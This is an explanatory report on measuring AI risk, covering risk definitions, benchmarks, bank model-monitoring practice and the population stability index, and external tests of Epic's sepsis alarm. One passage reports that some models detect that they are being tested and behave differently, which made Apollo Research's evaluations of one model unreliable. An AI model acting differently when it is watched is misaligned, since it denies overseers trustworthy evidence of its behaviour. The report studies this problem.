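# Measuring AI risks that are hard to quantify: metrics, missing benchmarks and continuous testing

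## What it takes to measure an AI risk

Measuring an AI risk means estimating how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Regulators want these estimates to decide which systems to restrict, companies want them before they release a product, and researchers need them to find out whether one safeguard works better than another. Developers now evaluate the capabilities of almost every model, though with very uneven rigour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda from a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 specialists. But there is often no reason to believe that a given test score has much to do with harm.

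### Risk and failure rate

Definitions of risk usually combine probability with severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for organisations that build or use AI, combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act similarly combines the probability of harm with its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adding up the results.

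The failure rate alone is not enough to measure an AI risk. Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs and marks them as edible or not. Users send it a million photographs a year, 10,000 of which show deadly species. Version A gets 20,000 photographs wrong, a failure rate of 2%, and 50 of those mistakes mark a deadly mushroom as edible. Version B gets only 10,000 wrong, or 1%, but 500 of its mistakes mark a deadly mushroom as edible. B has the lower failure rate, but if one user in ten eats what the app approves, B leads to 50 poisonings a year and A to 5.

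If either version is used in a classroom where nobody eats the specimens, the failure rate stays the same but the poisonings stop. This is why *CENTRY* treats risk as something that can change with the data, the model and the conditions of use, rather than as a fixed property of a model.

Each part of the definition is open to dispute. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability means little until someone specifies the event it refers to. With version A, the chance of a dangerous mistake is 1 in 20,000 per photograph. For a keen forager who takes 200 photographs a year, the annual chance is about 1 in 100, and for the app as a whole it is a near certainty every year. All three figures are correct, so a company can choose which to publish. Severity is even harder to assess when the harm is to a fundamental right, such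 as the right to a fair trial. Some legal scholars think that putting a value on such a right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues think rights and valuation can be reconciled if the assessor considers severity first and weighs the harm against the system's purpose.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a rival definition, in which risk combines uncertainty about the consequences with their severity. Two apps might each be estimated to cause 5 poisonings a year, one based on a decade of hospital records and the other on 200 test photographs. Both have the same expected harm, but that figure leaves out the difference in uncertainty, which a sensible regulator would take into account.

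### From concept to decision

Nobody observes safety directly. To measure the safety of a foraging app, people start from a concept ("safe for foragers") and choose a proxy, which is something measurable that stands in for it (correct identification of photographs). They then choose a metric, which is a rule that turns observations into a number (the share of deadly species that the app marks as edible). If they set a threshold of 1%, version A, at 0.5%, goes on sale and version B, at 5%, does not. Companies that want to compare their apps can use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Any of these steps can fail, and an early failure is hard to detect at the final step.

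The concept may be too vague to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a remedy from the social sciences, where researchers have spent decades measuring contested concepts like democracy and ideology. Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first has to define which groups and what counts as demeaning, then pick observable signs, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease, and only then decide who will count them: sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers. A colleague reviewing the plan might notice that the signs leave out common slurs. Careful counting can't fix this, because the fault is in the definition. Wallach and colleagues want the definition written out separately so that non-engineers can object to it.

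A well-defined concept can still have a poor proxy. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the concept it is named after, and much AI testing looks weak on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how developers of the most advanced models usually set their limits by capability, such as what a model can do for an attacker, instead of by the likelihood and severity of harm. This is understandable, since developers can't test a catastrophe before release the way they can test a capability, but it leaves out how many people would misuse the capability and what would stop them. Safety benchmarks often rest on a chain of several proxies, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds places where designers assume without argument that the links in the chain hold.

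The metric in turn needs ground truth, the correct answer or real outcome against which a tester judges an output. An expert with the specimen in hand can supply it for a mushroom, but experts disagree about other things. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models' responses on mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean hardly any. The average of their ratings may not be a reliable measurement, because another three psychiatrists might well produce a different one. The paper takes the result as a sign that "safety" needs a better definition here, and argues against giving up on the research.

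Setting a threshold requires a judgement that measurement cannot supply. NIST declines to say how much risk is tolerable because this depends on the context and on who bears the risk. Once a threshold exists, people aim for it. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum levels of reliability for evaluations but acknowledges that people could treat them as boxes to tick, even though a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing.

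At the last step, the person deciding may have an interest in the result. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, but it lets providers in the listed areas avoid that label if they judge that their system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that EU institutions have not set a method for calculating the risk. They say this is likely to lead to "risk hacking", where a company picks the calculation, or adjusts the features that go into it, so that its product falls into a category with fewer duties.

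### Base rates, baselines and drift

Interpreting even a sound metric requires context, such as the base rate, which is how common an event is in the population. Suppose the mushroom app adds an alarm for deadly species. Its sensitivity, the share of deadly mushrooms it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of harmless ones it leaves unflagged, is also 95%. If 10,000 of a million photographs show deadly mushrooms, the alarm goes off correctly 9,500 times and falsely 49,500 times, so only about one alarm in six is real. In a forest where a tenth of the mushrooms are deadly, the same alarm is right about two times in three. Where only 1% are deadly, users will probably learn to ignore the alarm, which creates another risk.

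A baseline is the level of performance or harm with which one compares a system. Fifty dangerous mistakes a year is alarming compared with a printed field guide that causes none, but reassuring if foragers would otherwise have guessed. The choice of baseline matters a lot for what developers call marginal risk, the risk a new system adds relative to that baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises organisations for using the idea inconsistently. If the baseline already includes similar systems from competitors, each new release can add very little risk while the total keeps growing.

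Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable. For example, a wet autumn brings up species that were rare in the test photographs, or a supplier updates the image model overnight. Drift is the main argument for post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system, continuous or at intervals, after people have begun to use it. Banks follow a routine for this, with fixed steps and responsibilities.

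### What makes AI risks hard to measure

NIST's framework lists seven difficulties, and several come from the way companies build and sell AI. The maker of the mushroom app has probably bought its image model from a third party, which may measure risk by a different method or not disclose its method. A test early in development can also give a different result from one later in the life cycle, and a risk can be hidden at first and grow as the system adapts. Laboratory findings may not hold in real-world settings, where people photograph mushrooms in poor light with a dirty lens. Emergent risks are hard to measure because nobody builds a metric for a harm that nobody has thought of.

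NIST saw no consensus on reliable metrics for risk and trustworthiness, and warned that the ones in use can be too simple, be easy to game or overlook differences between groups of people. Inscrutable systems are harder to measure because a tester who can't tell why a system gave a thousand good answers has little basis for predicting the next one. A system that takes over human work also needs a human baseline, which is hard to construct when the system does the work differently. For example, a mushroom-identification app might beat the average forager on common species but approve a death cap that any experienced forager would reject.

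NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low. A company is therefore wrong to present the absence of recorded harm as evidence of safety, and a critic is wrong to treat the absence of a good test as evidence of danger. Decisions still have to be made without a measurement, and Casper and Mindermann note that early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for clear evidence can mean acting too late.

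The list dates from 2023, and the framework that contains it is changing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor for comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

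Researchers have reached a similar diagnosis in more technical terms. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the agenda, says that metrology, the science of measurement, had only recently been studied in connection with AI risk. It finds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Benchmarks and audits often have weak internal validity (the score may reflect skill at taking tests), weak external validity (the result may not carry over to real use) and weak construct validity, especially for abstract concepts such as deception. Decision-makers therefore don't know how inaccurate their measurements are and need large safety margins.

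A year later, Casper and Mindermann still call the auditing of AI immature, and they report a problem missing from NIST's list: some models now detect that they are being tested and behave differently. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, that is, whether it behaves as its developers intend. Most of what engineers know about measurement assumes that the object being tested, such as a bridge or a drug, does not change its behaviour in response to the test.

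### Errors, impacts and security weaknesses

"AI risk" covers at least three kinds of target, and what stands in the way of a measurement is different for each.

Measurements of error usually lack ground truth. The correct answer may be a matter of opinion, arrive late, or be known only for some cases. A forager who eats a mushroom that an app approved finds out whether the app was right, but one who throws away a rejected mushroom never does. User complaints will therefore reveal wrongful approvals but almost no wrongful rejections. Rare errors also take very large samples to measure. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen photographs and see no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the usual 95% standard. At a million photographs a year, that rate would mean 1,000 dangerous mistakes.

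Negative impacts are changes in people's lives, and measuring them requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is often hard to get. If poisonings rise in the year of the app's launch, the cause could be the app, the wet autumn or a fashion for foraging. The victims may be dinner guests who never used the app, and NIST notes more generally that the people harmed are not always direct users. Casper and Mindermann call such consequences diffuse and systemic. Researchers can sometimes create the missing comparison, as in uplift studies, which measure how much better people with access to an AI system do at a task than people without it. Insurers' methods help when harm has a financial cost. According to Tegmark and colleagues, those methods can miss harms that arise from several risks interacting or from systemic factors that are hard to price.

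Security weaknesses have no stable probability of being exploited. The standard metric is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make a system do what the attacker wants, and it depends on who is attacking. Unlike someone uploading ordinary photographs, a malicious user tries to fool the app and will repeat whatever works, so a flaw that random testing would hit once in a million tries can be exploited every time once somebody knows about it. A security score therefore needs a description of the attacker. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2026), published in November, supplies some of the vocabulary by sorting attacks according to the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

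Even when the attacker is specified, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, as Casper and Mindermann stress. Testers can narrow the gap by removing a model's trained refusals, giving it tools or slightly altering its weights, and then testing it again. But established methods cannot yet estimate the worst case with confidence.

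## Bank models and the practice of continuous monitoring

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, how much capital to hold against losses and which payments to stop as possible fraud. A model that works in a boom can fail in a recession, and a bank that keeps using it to make loans may lose a lot of money before anyone notices. US supervisors have therefore long expected banks to keep testing a model for as long as they use it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on model risk, known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

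### The supervisors' guidance

Under SR 11-7, people who had not built a model had to validate it by checking whether it was sound and suited its purpose. The bank then had to monitor the model in use and compare its forecasts with outcomes. If a model predicted 200 defaults in a year and 300 occurred, the bank had to explain the difference. As late as October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, described the guidance as nearly 15 years old and never meaningfully updated, but still an effective foundation for banks adopting AI (CBA, 2025).

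Six months later, on 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the earlier guidance's main practices. Validators still examine a model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and review how it performs in use. Banks should still arrange "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed.

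The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Each bank decides how often to validate its models, and if the business need is urgent, it can start using a model before validation is complete, preferably with limits on its use. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, describes the change as a move to governance by materiality, which means that a bank spends most of its effort on models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it faces no supervisory criticism for doing so, although the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

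The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than the harms people usually mean by AI risk. An applicant whom a model wrongly rejects may lose a house, even though the bank loses only one customer. Other laws protect that applicant, but a bank that monitors only for its own losses has little reason to look for such cases.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks such as making payments. It still covers machine-learning models that score loan applications.

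### The monitoring loop

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and a model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The bank sorts applicants into four bands of equal size, with predicted default rates of 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. It lends to the three safer bands and refuses the riskiest.

Monitoring starts before launch, with a baseline. Validators run the model on past loans that the developers did not use, ideally from a later period. They record how the scores are distributed across the bands, how many borrowers in each band defaulted, and how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. A common measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

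Once the model is in use, the bank logs every application, with the inputs, the score, the decision, any override by a loan officer and the model version. The version is easy to forget, but without it nobody can tell whether a change in the results came from the applicants or the software.

Next, the bank needs ground truth. This is easy to get for loans because the bank sees whether each borrower repays, so it can use every loan it made. For other models, the bank has to take a sample and pay someone to find the right answers. For example, investigators might check 500 of the payments that a fraud model let through.

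Even with loans, a bank waits a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can find out some of this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, which costs money. It can also use missed payments in the first three months as an early proxy for default. In some other fields, the system's alarm changes the outcome, as when hospital staff treat a patient because a model predicted a crisis.

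The bank then computes its statistics and compares them with thresholds. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, gives a typical list of events that should lead to a new validation. They include a fall of 3 to 5 points in the ranking measure, a breach of a fairness limit, a jump in complaints and a significant change in who uses the model or for what. The blog advises writing the thresholds down beforehand, because examiners don't want to see them reconstructed after something has gone wrong. This seems right whatever examiners want, because a manager who sees the result before setting the threshold can usually find a reason to accept it.

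When a statistic crosses its threshold, someone has to find out why. The cause may be simple, such as a data supplier that has started reporting monthly income in the annual income field. If the model has deteriorated, the guidance mentions several remedies. The bank can apply an overlay, a manual correction such as adding two percentage points to every predicted default rate. It can also recalibrate the model, which keeps the ranking but adjusts the predicted rates to match recent experience, or build a new model. After any substantial change, the bank should validate again and record a new baseline, since the old one describes a model no longer in use.

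Repeated checking makes a false alarm more likely. If a monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Glide's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, the documentation of a software library, warns about this and offers an "anytime-valid" test, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its limit however often someone looks at the results. Such a test usually takes longer to detect a real change.

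### The population stability index

Because defaults take so long to show up, banks also watch for changes in who applies. A standard statistic for this is the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of applicants that the bank expected in each band with the share that actually arrived:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, the bank expected 25% of applicants in each band. One month, 35% fell into the safest band, 25% into the next, and 20% into each of the other two.

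| Band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 (riskiest) | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |

The products add up to about 0.056. No product can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a surplus in one band never cancels a shortage in another. If the expected and actual shares swap places, the result is the same. (In information theory, the index is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, added up in both directions.)

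By convention, a PSI above 0.1 is a warning, so 0.056 would not trigger one. Sources differ on the next threshold. Bizzi's *Continuous monitoring and evaluation*, a software vendor's description of its own routine, treats a value above 0.25 as severe and a reason to retrain the model, while RiskTemplate recommends a new validation at 0.20. These are industry conventions, and the supervisors' guidance leaves performance thresholds to the bank.

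A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust for sample size. For small changes, the PSI is close to the sum of (actual − expected)² / expected, which is the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of applicants. Chance alone produces an average PSI of about (number of bands − 1) / (number of applicants). With four bands and 10,000 applicants, that average is 0.0003, so a value of 0.056 reflects a real change in the population, even though it falls below the alarm level. A small bank with ten bands and 100 applicants would see an average PSI of 0.09 with no change in the population, and roughly one check in three would exceed 0.1.

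The choice of baseline matters just as much. If the shift to 35% happened gradually over five months and the bank compared each month with the one before, every monthly value would be about 0.002, too small to attract attention. Only a comparison with the original validation data would give 0.056.

The PSI detects changed inputs, not wrong decisions. If an advertising campaign brings in many cautious savers, the index may rise well above 0.25 while the model still predicts each applicant's risk correctly. The index would still be 0.056 if the extra ten points had arrived in the riskiest band instead of the safest.

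The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the largest employer in the region cuts overtime. Applicants report last year's income on the form, so they look the same as before, with 25% in each band and a PSI of zero. But the default rate in every band doubles. Borrowers in band 3 now default at 8%, the rate at which the bank turns people away, and the bank is still making 2,500 of these loans a month. The AUROC hardly changes either, because borrowers in the riskier bands are still more likely to default than the others. The bank can detect the problem by comparing predicted with actual defaults. It expected 175 defaults from each month's 7,500 loans but observed 350. But by the time the first month's figures are complete, the bank has made about 30,000 loans in band 3.

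A bank needs both checks because the PSI is available immediately but can only indicate a possible problem, and the outcomes that would confirm it or rule it out arrive a year later. Organisations that want to monitor generative AI often have only an early indicator like the PSI.

### Generative AI and the bank supervisors

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The guidance therefore covers the model behind a credit score that a loan officer relies on, but not a language model that summarizes the applicant's file for the same officer, although a bad summary can do as much damage as a bad score.

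American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that regulators made the exclusion because the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework. Many commentators instead read it as a sign that regulators were stepping back, but later events mostly support the opinion piece. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that by June regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group of the state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. However, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, promised a public request for information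 on banks' use of AI "in the near future", and in July CRA still described it as planned.

The OCC went further on 4 November, when it announced a framework for its own examiners in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). Citing an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call AI. The framework mainly concerns the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by what could happen if it failed and how much it can do without a human, and to give less weight to its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This departs from the April guidance, whose definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software.

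The framework is looser about monitoring than a bank might hope. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations for banks. A bank may adjust its metrics and thresholds to a system's consequences, autonomy, variability and rate of change, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events are difficult to monitor. Suppose a bank's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives seriously harmful advice in one out of 10,000, or ten a month. If the bank reviews a random 1% of conversations, it will find a harmful one about every ten months. Reviewing more of the conversations where harm is likely, such as those about missed payments, would help, as long as the bank corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall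 rate.

### What carries over to generative AI

Much of the banks' routine needs no change for other AI systems. A company can keep logs, appoint independent validators, set thresholds in advance and test again after an update, whether its system scores loans or writes letters. The difficulties lie in establishing a stable baseline and finding out whether the system's output was correct. A lender can do both easily, and it learns the correct answer by waiting to see whether the loan is repaid.

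*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), is the fullest survey of these difficulties. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest by following references. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks into themes, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report describes what practitioners find hard, but it cannot show how common each problem is or which matters most. The workshops also took place before much of the recent spread of AI agents.

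The report divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column apply them to a bank's chatbot.

| Category | Question | Example for a bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of answers about fees that are correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Whether customers understand that they can ask for a human |
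| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to extract another customer's data |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the chatbot gives the disclosures that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether customers end up with more debt |

Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, while security came up more in the papers. The team suggests that research may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, though people who run systems every day would probably talk more about users than academics do anyway.

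The first difficulty in monitoring a chatbot this way is setting a baseline. Participants complained of a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and some asked whether anyone had set performance baselines at all. Text doesn't fall naturally into bands as loan scores do. A bank could group customers' questions by topic and calculate a PSI for the topics, which would detect a rise in questions about mortgages but not whether the answers are right. A generative model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the baseline has to come from repeated runs.

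Incomplete logs also make monitoring difficult. The chatbot's model may run on one company's servers, its search tool on another's and its customer records at the bank, so no single log records everything that happened. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Combining their logs would help, but the logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. One participant asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy. Others pointed to employees who use AI through personal accounts, which leaves the employer with no log.

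Obtaining ground truth may be the hardest part of continuous monitoring. One paper in the review describes correct labels after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Customer feedback is a poor substitute for expert judgment, partly because customers may be happy with a wrong answer. One participant also said that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who respond tend to be unhappy.

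Many companies now use a second language model to grade the first. Bizzi, for instance, has a model score 1% of its outputs for accuracy and safety. These grades are a proxy, and the grader makes mistakes too. Prediction-powered inference, which Glide's monitor builds on, can correct for them. Suppose a grader reads 10,000 answers and marks 4% as wrong. Experts read a random 500 of these and find 32 errors, while the grader found 22 in the same 500. The grader is therefore missing about two errors per hundred answers, so the corrected estimate is 6%. If the grader's verdicts correlate reasonably well with the experts', this estimate is more precise than one based on the 500 expert readings alone. The correction still depends on experts who agree with each other, and it goes out of date when the chatbot or its users change, so companies have to keep paying experts to read new answers.

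A good statistic is of little use if nobody acts on it. Participants said it was unclear what to do once a monitor found an anomaly, or where to report bad model behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, in which people look where data are easy to find. For a chatbot, this could mean carefully tracking response times without checking the advice it gives.

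Several participants described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, especially when it involves human reviewers or agents that work on long tasks. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and one participant reported waiting months for permission to run a field study. Companies also have little incentive to pay for monitoring or publish their findings. A bank that monitors its loan model protects its own money, but when a chatbot's mistakes mainly harm its users, the company that would pay for monitoring is often not the one that would benefit.

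Who should do the monitoring and how often is also unsettled. The April guidance tells banks to name the people responsible for each stage of a model's life, and its principles apply to vendors' models even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The companies in a chatbot's supply chain have no such arrangement by default. NIST's *New Report* lists how often to monitor as an open question, along with how monitoring relates to auditing and how to balance automated and human checks. There is probably no single right frequency. An hourly check makes sense for outages, but a monthly one may be too frequent for a rare harm, because a month's sample will usually contain no cases.

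Rao and colleagues note that a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum, M-25-21, includes continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies, and the EU's AI Act also imposes monitoring duties. But without trusted standards for monitoring methods, an agency can comply in good faith and still choose a statistic that, like the PSI in the overtime example, stays at zero while the decisions get worse.

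## A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that can detect sepsis before the staff do. Such software is harder to test than a credit model. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, and researchers disagree about how to identify the cases afterwards.

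More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018, the company released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. If the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, staff receive an alarm. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

### The 2021 test

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

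| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It stayed silent in 29,775 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. A nurse who receives an alarm needs a different figure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alarms that are correct. As with the mushroom alarm, it depends on the base rate:

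PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With sepsis in 7% of stays, the share of alarms that were correct was 0.33 × 0.07 / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93), or about 0.13. The unrounded counts give 12%, so roughly seven out of eight alarms were false.

The formula gives a higher PPV where sepsis is more common, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the same version performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital with many sepsis cases therefore can't assume that its actual PPV will be as high as the calculated one.

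Many of the correct alarms were also of little use, because only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alarms to find one such patient.

### The dispute over the metric

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts.

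Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Billing records are plentiful, but they are a poor proxy for the disease because hospitals and departments bill differently. The Michigan team instead used a definition closer to that of the US public health authorities, based on either surveillance criteria or diagnosis codes combined with clinical signs.

The choice of starting time probably matters even more. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 and a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00. The score crosses the threshold at 11:00, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. The alarm came two hours before the patient met the criteria, but an hour after the doctor had acted, so it gave the staff no new information. Epic's developers had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, so they trained the model on the cases that clinicians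 recognised, at the time they recognised them. The first version even used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Whether 0.63 or Epic's range is the better measure depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that wants a list of its probable sepsis cases could reasonably count late alarms. But Epic sold the model as a way to predict sepsis, and for that purpose the Michigan team's choice seems clearly better.

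### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest outside test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

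| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold score | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold. On the same patients, the old version had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. This time the range Epic reported, 0.83 to 0.86, was close to what outsiders found.

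A low base rate limits the PPV of even a good model. MetroHealth had the best AUROC and specificity but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The alarm thresholds also differ greatly. A score of 20 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not at the other three sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alarms.

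The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Counting the excluded Michigan patients as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

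Wong and colleagues also compared the alarm with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the alarm was correct, it typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians acted, depending on the site. This is good evidence that the new version adds information, which the 2021 study had given reason to doubt. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alarm reduces deaths.

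When a meta-analysis criticised Epic's prediction models, a company spokesperson told the health-care reporter Anuja Vaidya that most of the studies in it concerned first-generation models, and that the four-site study had independently validated the current one. The AUROC in that study supports the claim of validation, but the study also warns of low PPV, many alarms and large differences between hospitals.

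### Counting patients or counting alarms

The AUROC values in the table count each hospital visit as one prediction. But a patient who stays five days receives 480 scores, and nurses have to deal with every alarm those scores set off.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated performance at both the patient level and the prediction level for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. For the patient level, the usual method, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. For the prediction level, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

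| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per correct one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level method overstates the model's performance. If a patient has ten false alarms on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, the method doesn't count Monday's false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually go home within hours, so they have little time to set off a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues argue that the resulting AUROC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes. They acknowledge that the prediction-level figures depend on the choice of time windows and are harder to interpret.

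The gap was smaller in the four-site study, where the alarm's prediction-level AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours was 0.75 to 0.85. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alarms to find one case. One likely reason is that the Boston hospitals used Epic's general version without local tuning. The two teams also calculated their averages differently.

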